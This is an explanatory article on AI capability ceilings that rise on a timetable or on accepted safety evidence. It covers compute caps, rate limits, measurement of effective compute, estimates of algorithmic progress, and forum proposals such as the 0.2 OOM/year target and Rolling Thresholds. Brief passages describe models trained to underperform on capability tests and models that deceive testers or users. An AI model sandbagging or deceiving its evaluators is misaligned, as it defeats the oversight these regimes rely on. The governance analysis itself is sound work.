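# AI capability ceilings that rise on a timetable or on safety evidence

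## What it means for a limit on AI to move

A moving ceiling is an upper limit on artificial intelligence systems that a government or a group of companies intends to raise over time under a rule stated in advance. The limit may apply to the computing power used to train a model, the model's measured abilities, or the risk it poses. It is one of several ways to slow the development of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls the general aim "pacing the frontier", which means controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in one country or in the world.

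The question became urgent in the second half of 2026. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberate pacing, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. By 30 November, both OpenAI (*People must remain in control of the future*) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), were asking for common limits on how far or how fast the frontier may advance.

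### Caps, rate limits and the hybrid

The easiest thing to limit is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and report that the compute used in AI training runs has grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

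A level cap is one fixed value that no system may exceed. If a law forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP, for example, a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP is as illegal in 2037 as in 2027. An inspector needs only one measurement, but the number is hard to choose. A cap low enough to matter now will keep forbidding the same things however much researchers learn about safety, while a cap high enough for companies to accept for a decade would restrict nothing for years. The AI Futures Project faces this problem when it considers capping the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. The project thinks a constant threshold would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high, and the version in its main list of options has a threshold that could rise.

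A rate limit restricts how much the frontier may grow over a period, relative to its level at the start. Suppose this year's largest training run may be at most 1.58 times as large as last year's. That is growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), since one OOM is a factor of ten and 10^0.2 is about 1.58. If last year's largest run used 10^27 FLOP, this year's limit is 1.58 × 10^27 FLOP. Heim and Koessler report fourfold growth per year, or about 0.6 OOM, which would take three years under this limit.

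Unlike the cap, the rate limit sets a pace. But the inspector needs two measurements to enforce it, and one may concern a model that a different company trained a year ago and doesn't want to discuss. The limit is also based on the current frontier, even if an illegal run set it. If someone illegally trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, next year's limit becomes 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP, unless the law excludes illegal runs from the baseline.

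A moving ceiling is attractive because it sets a pace, as a rate limit does, but can be enforced like a cap. Suppose a regulator limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP in 2027, 1.58 × 10^27 in 2028, and 2.5 × 10^27 in 2029. An inspector only has to compare each run with the current limit and never has to establish what anyone else trained last year. The schedule still controls how fast the largest permitted run can grow.

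### What the inspector measures

How easy her job is depends on what the limit measures. A limit on training compute makes it easier because companies can calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as data centre owners, can verify the figure without learning trade secrets.

Even so, someone has to decide which computation counts toward the limit. The recitals to the European Union's 2024 AI Act include the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main pre-training run, partly because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to measure again each time. They concede that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That matters for a ceiling because a company could stop its pre-training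 run just under the limit and keep improving the model by other means.

Another weakness of raw compute is that a limit in FLOP loosens as algorithms improve, even if the number stays the same, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting training compute for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. Heim and Koessler rate it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

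A limit can also apply directly to capability. A capability index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score; the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Inspectors can score a model only once it exists, so a company may discover that it has broken a capability ceiling only after building the model. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most of this by fine-tuning the models on the relevant tasks and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of it, but this assumes that auditors have a good deal of access.

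Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can measure it directly. Assessors have to estimate it, typically from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Futures Project regards risk as the better target but compute as the safer one to entrust to a government. Records can expose an official who lets a favoured company use more compute than allowed, whereas nobody can prove bias when an assessor slants a judgement about risk.

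### A timetable and a staircase

Moving ceilings come in two basic forms. A scheduled ceiling rises on dates fixed in advance, and the simplest timetable is

C(t) = C0 × g^t

where C0 is the ceiling at the start, g is the factor by which it rises each year and t is the number of years since the start. With C0 = 10^27 FLOP and g = 1.58, the ceiling stands at 1.58 × 10^27 after one year, 4 × 10^27 after three and 10^28 after five. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that climbs 0.2 OOM a year. Setting g = 1 gives back the level cap.

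The formula looks like a rate limit, and the two would give the same ceiling if every company always trained right up to the limit. They differ when companies hold back. Suppose the largest run stays at 10^27 FLOP for two years. The rate limit then allows 1.58 × 10^27, because it builds on what companies actually did, whereas the timetable allows 2.5 × 10^27. Under a timetable, unused growth accumulates, and a company may use two years' worth in one jump. A scheduled ceiling therefore limits where the frontier can be on a given date, but does much less to limit how suddenly it gets there. On the other hand, an illegal run doesn't change the timetable, because the formula uses no observed values after C0.

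A timetable cannot respond to news. Whoever sets it chooses g by guessing how fast safety research will go, and the ceiling rises on schedule even if the guess was bad.

An evidence-contingent ceiling rises only when reviewers have accepted specified safety evidence. Picture a staircase with levels L_0 < L_1 < L_2 and so on. The ceiling starts at L_0. It moves from L_(k−1) to L_k when reviewers accept a package of evidence E_k, which the rule describes beforehand. At any time, then,

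C(t) = L_k, where k is the highest step such that reviewers have accepted E_1 through E_k by time t.

This formula has no dates, so the pace depends on how fast researchers produce the evidence and how fast reviewers assess it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks for this form of limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he wants a first limit on development together with "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". Raising the limit in steps leaves the daily inspection as mechanical as before. If the levels are in FLOP, the inspector still compares the FLOP used with the FLOP allowed, and the contestable judgements about safety come up only when someone applies to raise the ceiling.

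Those judgements are hard because nobody may lawfully train a model at the next level to see what it does. E_k has to come from models at or below L_(k−1), so reviewers must extrapolate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* has an example of how this could go wrong. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Even if they are right, that would help a reviewer only a little, because whether a model can complete a dangerous task is often all-or-nothing too. Small steps between levels help by shortening the extrapolation, but they require more reviews.

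### When the date and the evidence disagree

Nothing prevents a rule from using a timetable and a staircase together. Let t_k be the scheduled date for step k, let e_k be the date on which reviewers accept its evidence, and let r_k be the date on which the ceiling actually rises. If the rule requires both, the ceiling rises at the later date:

r_k = max(t_k, e_k)

If either one suffices, it rises at the earlier date:

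r_k = min(t_k, e_k)

Under a third form, the ceiling rises on t_k unless someone shows cause to stop it. If someone does, the ceiling stays where it is until the objection has been met. Suppose step 1 is scheduled for 1 January 2028.

| Rule | Reviewers accept the evidence on 1 October 2027 | Reviewers accept it on 1 July 2028 | Reviewers never accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 | No rise |
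| Either suffices | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| On the date unless someone shows cause | 1 January 2028, if no objection succeeds | 1 January 2028, if no objection succeeds | 1 January 2028, if no objection succeeds |

If the ceiling rises only when the scheduled date has arrived and the safety evidence is good enough, it can't rise faster than the timetable, and weak evidence can delay it indefinitely. If either condition is enough, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the timetable, and good evidence can raise it sooner. Both of these very different policies might be summarized as "a schedule combined with safety evidence".

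When a rise requires both a set date to have passed and reviewers to have accepted the safety evidence, the ceiling can rise several steps at once. Suppose steps 2 and 3 have the dates 1 January 2029 and 1 January 2030, and reviewers reject everything until the middle of 2030, when they accept all three packages together. All three dates have passed, so the ceiling rises three steps in a day. Drafters can avoid this by counting from the last rise instead of from the calendar, setting t_k = r_(k−1) + 12 months. Steps 2 and 3 then follow in mid-2031 and mid-2032 at the earliest, but the schedule never makes up the lost time.

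### Who has to prove what

Any rule for moving a limit needs a default for when the evidence is missing, late or disputed. That default determines who bears the burden of proof.

If the rule requires both the date and the evidence, the ceiling stays in place until the company persuades the reviewers, who can delay frontier development by doing nothing, whether from caution or because they are short of staff. If the ceiling rises on the date unless someone shows cause why it shouldn't, an objector must have a case ready by then, about models that the company knows far better than the objector does. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, would strengthen the objector's position. Amodei wants legislation to require them, and Anthropic has begun to work with them. If either the date or the evidence is enough, an objector can do nothing to stop the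 ceiling from rising once the date arrives.

Amodei has also proposed something close to the show-cause form. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation, and the wait would then end unless the responsible agency extended it.

The default also affects which tests companies run. A company gains little from a test that might give someone grounds to object if the ceiling will otherwise rise automatically. If the company needs approval, it has a strong reason to produce evidence, but also to produce flattering evidence and to pressure the reviewers. The AI Futures Project calls that pressure a serious weakness of regulating by safety case. Putting the burden on the developer still seems better wherever a mistaken rise could be irreversible, because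 a mistaken delay can usually be reversed. The argument for doing so is weaker if competitors outside the rule would use the delay to overtake the companies bound by it.

The EU's AI Act already shifts the burden of proof at a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest the classification but must then demonstrate, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no such risk. Below the threshold, the Commission can still classify a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but the Commission has to make the case.

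### Thresholds that only trigger duties

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP imposes duties on companies that cross it but does not cap how much compute they may use to train a model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties as notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 similarly required reporting above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it.

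A trigger can also move, so it is easy to confuse with a moving limit. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold over time as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission has been reviewing the figure. But raising a trigger only releases smaller models from paperwork and doesn't change how large the largest models can grow. Heim and Koessler give reasons both for lowering a compute trigger (better algorithms make small training runs more dangerous) and for raising it (models above the line may turn out to pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings ever smaller firms into scope).

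A ceiling needs a more accurate measurement than a filter does. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an "initial filter", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats it as a trigger for further scrutiny. A filter can be crude because, if it catches a harmless model, the company only has to fill in some forms and a closer evaluation corrects the mistake. A ceiling would prevent anyone from building that model. The arguments these works make for compute as a filter therefore do not by themselves justify using it as a ceiling. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Such a restriction is close to a staircase, because regulators would lift it when the evidence allows.

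## Training-compute limits that rise by the calendar

Two proposals from online AI safety forums would limit the size of training runs and raise the limit on a schedule. One draws a single line on a graph and specifies no institution. The other draws two lines and adds inspectors and an international board that can lower them. Both proposals limit computation, so both have to account for a given number of operations producing more capability every year.

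### A 2°C target for training runs

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from March 2023, proposes that humanity keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. The proposal is meant as a single sentence for people to rally around, like the 2°C target for global warming, which people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies. The author therefore deliberately offers no justification for the target and no policy for meeting it. The figure of 0.2 comes from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla.

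To measure growth, the author proposes a model's Effective Training Footprint, the total number of FLOP used to train it since its parameters were randomly initialised. If a company builds on an existing model, the new footprint includes the old one. If it joins several models into one system, their footprints add up. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the FLOP needed to reach a given score on downstream tasks by a factor of r, the footprint of every model trained with that innovation is multiplied by r.

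Suppose a company trains a base model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes it with another 0.5 × 10^24 and couples it to a second model that took 1 × 10^24. The system's footprint is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company used a new technique throughout that cut the necessary compute to a third, the footprint is multiplied by three, to 1.35 × 10^25. This measure covers much more than the main pre-training run, so a company can't avoid the limit by fine-tuning afterwards.

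The ceiling itself is

log10 f(x) = 0.2x + 24

where f(x) is the largest footprint any model may have x years after 2022. The constant is 24 because the footprint in 2022 was about 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling therefore rises 1.58-fold each year and tenfold in five. The slogan is about a growth rate, but the formula is a scheduled ceiling, since f depends on the date and on nothing that anyone actually trains.

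| Year | Permitted footprint (FLOP) | If compute had grown 0.5 OOM a year | If compute had grown fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2023 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

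The post's estimate of actual growth was 0.5 OOM a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOM, for the most compute-intensive models, and says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling doesn't reach 10^26 until 2032. It is about a sixteenth of that in 2026 and reaches 10^25 in 2027, the level at which the EU's AI Act starts to presume systemic risk.

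The author chose 1 January 2022 as the line's starting point because, if it started on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a laxer limit could get one by stalling. The earlier date meant that the ceiling started below the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 after using an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the formula would not permit a model of that size until 29 March 2029. (If the ceiling rose once a year, as in the table, GPT-4 would have to wait until January 2030.) The author is content with this delay, during which people could enjoy an "AI Summer Harvest" as the economy absorbs the systems it already has. The author estimates that the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT.

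### Two limits that rise every day

The other proposal is David A. Dalrymple's "Compute Thresholds", which the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists with a subtitle about the risk of a "lab leak" accident during training. Because Dalrymple is worried about what happens during training, his rules apply to the computation as it runs.

A run above the lower limit, the Frontier threshold, may go ahead only with inspectors watching. A run above the higher limit, the Horizon threshold, is forbidden unless it gets an exemption. Dalrymple doesn't give numbers for the thresholds, but suppose they were 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^24 would need no inspectors, a run of 5 × 10^25 would need them, and a run of 2 × 10^26 would need an exemption. To get one, the company would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that its safety mechanisms are adequate, and the representative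 of every country in the agreement would have to agree.

The inspectors work for a state or an international body and must have no past or present conflict of interest with the company. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, and a fixed share of the run's compute budget is reserved for oversight. If the tests suggest that the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, the inspectors can halt the run immediately, and the company can appeal. Whether precautions are adequate depends on standards for areas such as cybersecurity and formal verification, but Dalrymple admits that most of these standards have not been written yet. Until they are, the inspectors have little basis for deciding when to halt a run.

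Dalrymple counts compute even more broadly than the footprint does. The total includes every computation in the model's causal history back to before September 2021, so it covers base models and any model that may have generated some of the training data. The weight of each operation depends on its numerical precision. A multiplication of 8-bit numbers counts as 1 "standard FLOP", a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 4-bit one as 0.7.

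Both thresholds rise slightly every calendar day on an explicit schedule. Dalrymple argues that daily steps avoid the shock of a sudden increase in capabilities when a "pause" ends. At 0.2 OOM a year, each daily step would be about 0.13 percent, so a company would gain almost nothing by waiting until the next day. If the limits instead rose 58 percent at once each January, every company near them would have a reason to hold back its big run in autumn and start it in January, at the same time as everyone else.

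This seems right but incomplete, because daily steps make the limit rise smoothly but not the compute that companies use. A company that trains one flagship model a year will still increase its training compute by 58 percent between models, and by more if it has skipped a year, since the limit keeps rising in the meantime. The inspectors address this problem better than the daily schedule does, because they can stop a training run partway through the increase.

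The expert board can also vote to lower the thresholds when someone makes a discovery that affects compute efficiency. Dalrymple wants this process to be very rapid but still legally formal. For a model trained with the discovery, dividing the threshold by r has the same effect as multiplying the footprint by r. But a lower threshold also binds companies that don't have the discovery, perhaps because a competitor is keeping it secret. The footprint rule burdens only the companies that use the discovery, but someone has to identify them.

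### What better algorithms do to the timetable

Some adjustment of this kind is essential. Suppose a ceiling on raw compute rises by 0.2 OOM a year while algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which is 0.48 OOM. Orders of magnitude add, so effective compute grows by

0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 OOM a year,

or a factor of about 4.8. After five years the largest permitted run has grown tenfold in raw FLOP and about 2,400-fold in effective compute. To keep effective compute to 0.2 OOM a year, the raw ceiling would have to *fall* by 0.28 OOM a year, which means nearly halving every year. A schedule that only goes up is moving in the wrong direction.

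By the same arithmetic, the 2029 date for GPT-4 is too late. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell threefold each year after its release, a company could have matched it by the end of 2024 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount the ceiling allowed by then. Without the correction for r, the apparent six-year moratorium on GPT-4's abilities lasts less than two years.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), and newer estimates fall on both sides of it. The lowest and most recent estimate is from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), which found that the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using at most 10^19 FLOP each. They give several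 reasons why their estimate could be too low, including that some improvements help only in much larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a factor of about 2.1 a year for 2012 to 2023 by comparing old and new designs in small experiments and extrapolating to larger scales.

Studies of real frontier models give higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a sixfold gain a year, though their results ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature, finds error bars from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence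 Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest central estimate, about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Effective growth when raw compute grows 0.2 OOM a year | Effective growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
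| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 0.40 OOM | 95× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 0.52 OOM | 410× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 0.68 OOM | 2,400× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 0.98 OOM | 78,000× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1.2 OOM | 1 million × |
| MIRI | 20× | 1.5 OOM | 32 million × |

Raw compute grows tenfold in every row. Whoever sets the timetable's slope is therefore choosing between outcomes that differ by a factor of more than 300,000, before considering the error bars.

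The studies disagree partly because some cover only pre-training, while others include the gains from later training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that estimates can also agree while measuring different things. Three well-known figures imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but two of them are for training a model and the third is for running one.

Simply adding the two growth rates may also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gain they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more as a company uses more compute. If most progress is like that, a ceiling on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and 0.68 OOM would be too high. This is the most favorable finding for compute timetables in the recent literature, but it is far from secure. The experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that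 the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, capabilities would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with the frontier's actual rate of 0.55.

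All of this describes research that people do with some help from machines. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that a company going as fast as it can would gain about 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. The 0.2 target allows 6 OOM in total from 2020 to 2050.

### Who measures the gain, and when

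The post that proposed the 0.2 target includes a factor r in the footprint to account for this problem. If somebody could measure r correctly and promptly, the ceiling would apply to effective compute and the table above would no longer matter. But the post doesn't assign this job to anyone, and recent research suggests it would be hard.

The rule covers a "major algorithmic innovation", but much of the gain may come from something else. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the necessary compute by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of only 3.7. A regulator who reads the rule literally will miss most of the gain. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, which is far too high, because the joint improvement was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, multiplying the separate gains predicted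 a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9. So a regulator can't assess each innovation as it arrives and multiply the gains to get the total.

There may be no single r. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Small experiments can therefore understate what an innovation does in a frontier run, and the only sure way to learn the right number is to carry out the frontier run, which the ceiling is supposed to control. The result depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large Transformers of one modern type whose efficiency gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM and does not grow when measured against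 an ordinary Transformer, and a company could defend either figure.

The company that makes a discovery is the first to know about it and has a strong incentive not to disclose it, because declaring r = 3 cuts its own compute allowance to a third. Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a model, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training to estimate its trend reliably. Inspectors of Dalrymple's kind, who are present during the run, would be much better placed to find out. A late correction matters more for a ceiling than for the reporting thresholds that Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep up to date, because by then the model the ceiling was meant to prevent already exists.

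In tests on simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' combined scale took two to three months to reveal that the pace of progress had doubled. When there had been no acceleration, the method still raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases on average. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which is reasonable, but a board that lowered a legal limit at every alarm would soon lose the companies' cooperation. On real data, the method showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024, just below the alarm threshold of 2, so a board that relied on it would not have acted.

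A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested avoiding r altogether by limiting performance, so that the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks could rise by no more than some percentage each year. That would capture faster algorithms and fine-tuning along with compute. A reply welcomed the idea but proposed to keep limiting compute directly and use the benchmarks to adjust the limit, comparing them to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. This seems the better version, because a company can still work out before training whether its run is legal.

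The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, now provides something like the basket. The hard part is converting benchmark scores back into FLOP, which requires estimating how much extra compute raises the score. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is fourfold a year using LLaMA 2 and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1. Holding effective growth to 0.2 OOM would mean cutting next year's ceiling to 40 percent of this year's at the first rate, or to 8 percent at the second. The commenter also worried that companies would branch out into problems the basket doesn't contain.

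### Why not halt instead?

Another commenter asked whether the purpose of a fixed exponential was to relieve pressure in the industry, to get advanced AI within our lifetimes, or to sound reasonable to policymakers. This commenter preferred a moratorium until there was some measurable progress in understanding AI systems, and noted that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade. The reply was that the target would in effect be a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had exceeded it.

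That doesn't answer the question, because the commenter wanted a halt that lasts until people understand more. Under the target, the halt would end on a set date whatever people understand by then, and even that date holds only if somebody applies r. The better defence of the exponential is probably the post's starting point, that people who disagree about what counts as understanding can still agree on a number.

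They might not agree on this number, though. A third commenter thought the ceiling would have to start at the current frontier, since otherwise every company without its own GPT-4 would be accepting second-class status until 2029. The author argued that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten everybody else, and that GPT-4 gives OpenAI no such power. Finally, the author said that the post proposes a target and leaves enforcement to others, which is fair but leaves the hardest objection unanswered.

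Commenters also debated "overhang", the computing power that exists but that nobody may use in a single run. One argued that if the limit rises no faster than hardware improves, the overhang never shrinks, and someone who breaks the rules can leap far ahead of everyone who obeys them. The limit should therefore rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Somebody pointed out that it already does, since 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year means doubling every 18 months. But Moore's law amounts to 0.15 OOM a year, so the gap closes by only 0.05 OOM a year. The largest runs in 2026 are about 1.2 OOM above the limit, so even if spending on chips never grew again, the limit would not catch up with the hardware until about 2050, the year the target expires. Another participant was willing to accept the overhang, arguing that stopping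 defectors might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry.

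## Rolling Thresholds: fixed rounds of training, testing and approval

Dalrymple's limits rise a little every day so that no company gains by waiting for the next rise. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, which the forum writer Larks posted in January 2025, instead proposes a limit that jumps once per round. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) All the frontier companies would train, submit and release their models on the same calendar. One regulator would run the rounds and keep unapproved models off the market.

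The plan assumes that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, need models close to the frontier to make progress. It also assumes that tests designed around one generation of models work well for evaluating the next. If both are true, it makes sense to raise the capability ceiling one step, study the models at that level, and then raise it again.

### One round, from January to December

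The plan gives no figures, so suppose the limit on training runs rises from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028 and triples again in each later round.

Each company that wants to train a cutting-edge model first files a plan with the regulator, stating how it expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit and training starts. Inspectors don't watch the training, though they would under Dalrymple's rules. Larks admits that the proposal doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training, though variants could.

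Companies submit their finished models by 30 June, and the regulator then has six months to test them. It keeps updating its tests and may keep some of them secret. Outsiders also get limited access to the models so they can try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour. Rival companies are included in the hope that a company that has fixed a flaw in its own model will look for the same flaw in the others.

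On 31 December the regulator approves the models that behaved as their makers predicted and showed no sign of misalignment, deception or unsafe behaviour. The prediction requirement rewards companies that understand their models, but it also rewards vague predictions. The plan doesn't specify whether the regulator may reject a prediction that rules nothing out.

Approval lets a company sell the model for almost any purpose. Larks compares this to medicine, where doctors may prescribe a drug for other conditions once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for one. Models two or three generations behind the frontier leave the regime, and anyone may train them without oversight.

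The plan leaves open how large the next step should be, whether to measure it in FLOP or in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and whether the regulator may change it with notice. The plan is meant to prevent larger runs until researchers have had time to study the current models and build tests from them, and it gives researchers a year with the approved models to do this. But if rounds are yearly, the larger runs start on 1 January 2029, the day after approval, and the regulator needs the new tests by July. To give researchers their full year first, each round would have to last two years. Tripling the limit every two years would raise it by 0.24 OOM a year, about half the pace of yearly rounds and close to the 0.2 target.

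### What happens when a model fails

| Part of the round | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Rise in the training limit | 1 January, if the regulator has approved at least some models of the previous size |
| Deadline for joint testing | 30 June |
| Permission to sell | Test results, and not before 31 December |
| End of oversight for an older size | The frontier moving on by two or three generations |

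The training limit therefore rises once a set date has arrived and a finding about safety has been made. But the finding doesn't have to cover every company's model. If ten companies submit models and nine fail because their models deceived the testers, the limit still rises in January for all ten. A company that fails can't sell its model, but the plan doesn't stop it from training a larger one in the next round.

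Because one passing model is enough to raise the limit, the condition becomes easier to meet as more companies take part. Suppose ten companies each submit a dangerous model and the tests catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. With a single company it would be 20 percent. A stricter rule could require most of the submitted models to pass, but then a few careless companies could delay everyone else.

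Letting rivals test each other's models should catch some of these errors. It works best for flaws that one company has fixed and another hasn't. If every company has the same flaw, none of them gains by pointing it out, since the regulator might then approve none of them and postpone the next limit.

A danger found during testing is fairly easy to handle, because the regulator can start testing every model for it. But if researchers discover in March 2029 that a model approved in December deceives its users, the larger runs will already be under way, and the plan has no recall procedure. The FDA does have one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, says Congress gave the agency power to recall and seize products in 1938, after a drug containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people.

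If no model passes, the limit doesn't rise until some do. Larks argues that the worst case is still only delay, because every model is free of regulation after two generations. That is true for a company whose rivals keep passing, but if the regulator approves nobody, there is no next generation and older models never become free of it. The rule is also too generous when some models do pass. A model that the regulator refused for deception in 2028 could become legal to train without oversight in 2030, even if nobody had fixed the problem. Society may be better protected by then, since stronger approved models will be available, but the plan doesn't require anyone to check that it is.

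### Companies that finish early or late

A company that finishes training in February gets the same approval date as one that finishes in June, so it can spend the extra months on its own safety tests without losing customers to a faster rival. This is the plan's main measure against racing, and it is a good one as far as sales are concerned.

A company that submits on 1 July has missed the deadline. The regulator evaluates late models in order of submission, after the models that arrived on time. If the regulator needs the whole six months for the first group, the late model reaches the market well into 2029, when the next generation may be only months away. Companies therefore have a strong reason to meet the deadline, though none to submit first, and a company that is behind schedule in June will be tempted to skip its own checks.

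The deadline also favours whoever owns the most chips. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would keep about 600,000 Nvidia A100s busy for 26 weeks. A company with half as many has to train a smaller model or miss the deadline.

One reader asked why the limit couldn't rise smoothly instead, with a fixed period of training and testing for each model. That would also remove the incentive to rush, without making everybody train at once. The author replied that smaller steps could make the tests more reliable, since each model would differ less from those researchers had already studied, but that companies would hurry to launch before their models became outdated, and the regulator could no longer compare models side by side. The loss of side-by-side comparison seems a real drawback. Whether companies would rush depends on how long the fixed period is and whether the regulator enforces it, and the shared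 calendar has a similar problem in June.

### Why a company would obey

The plan relies mainly on access to the American market. Frontier training runs are so expensive that a company would be foolish to train a model it couldn't sell in the United States. Larks observes that drug companies abandon drugs the FDA would reject, even when their own country's regulator would approve them, because the American market is so profitable. Much of that profitability comes from American drug prices. The plan would make the American AI market attractive by regulating approved models very lightly, so that businesses can easily build on them. Other countries could set up their own regulators, share one, or defer to the American one, and chip export controls would pressure countries that refused to cooperate.

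Suppose a company expects to earn S from an approved model, has a chance p of getting approval, and could gain O by breaking the training limit and using the resulting model outside the regime. Roughly, the company obeys if

p × S > O

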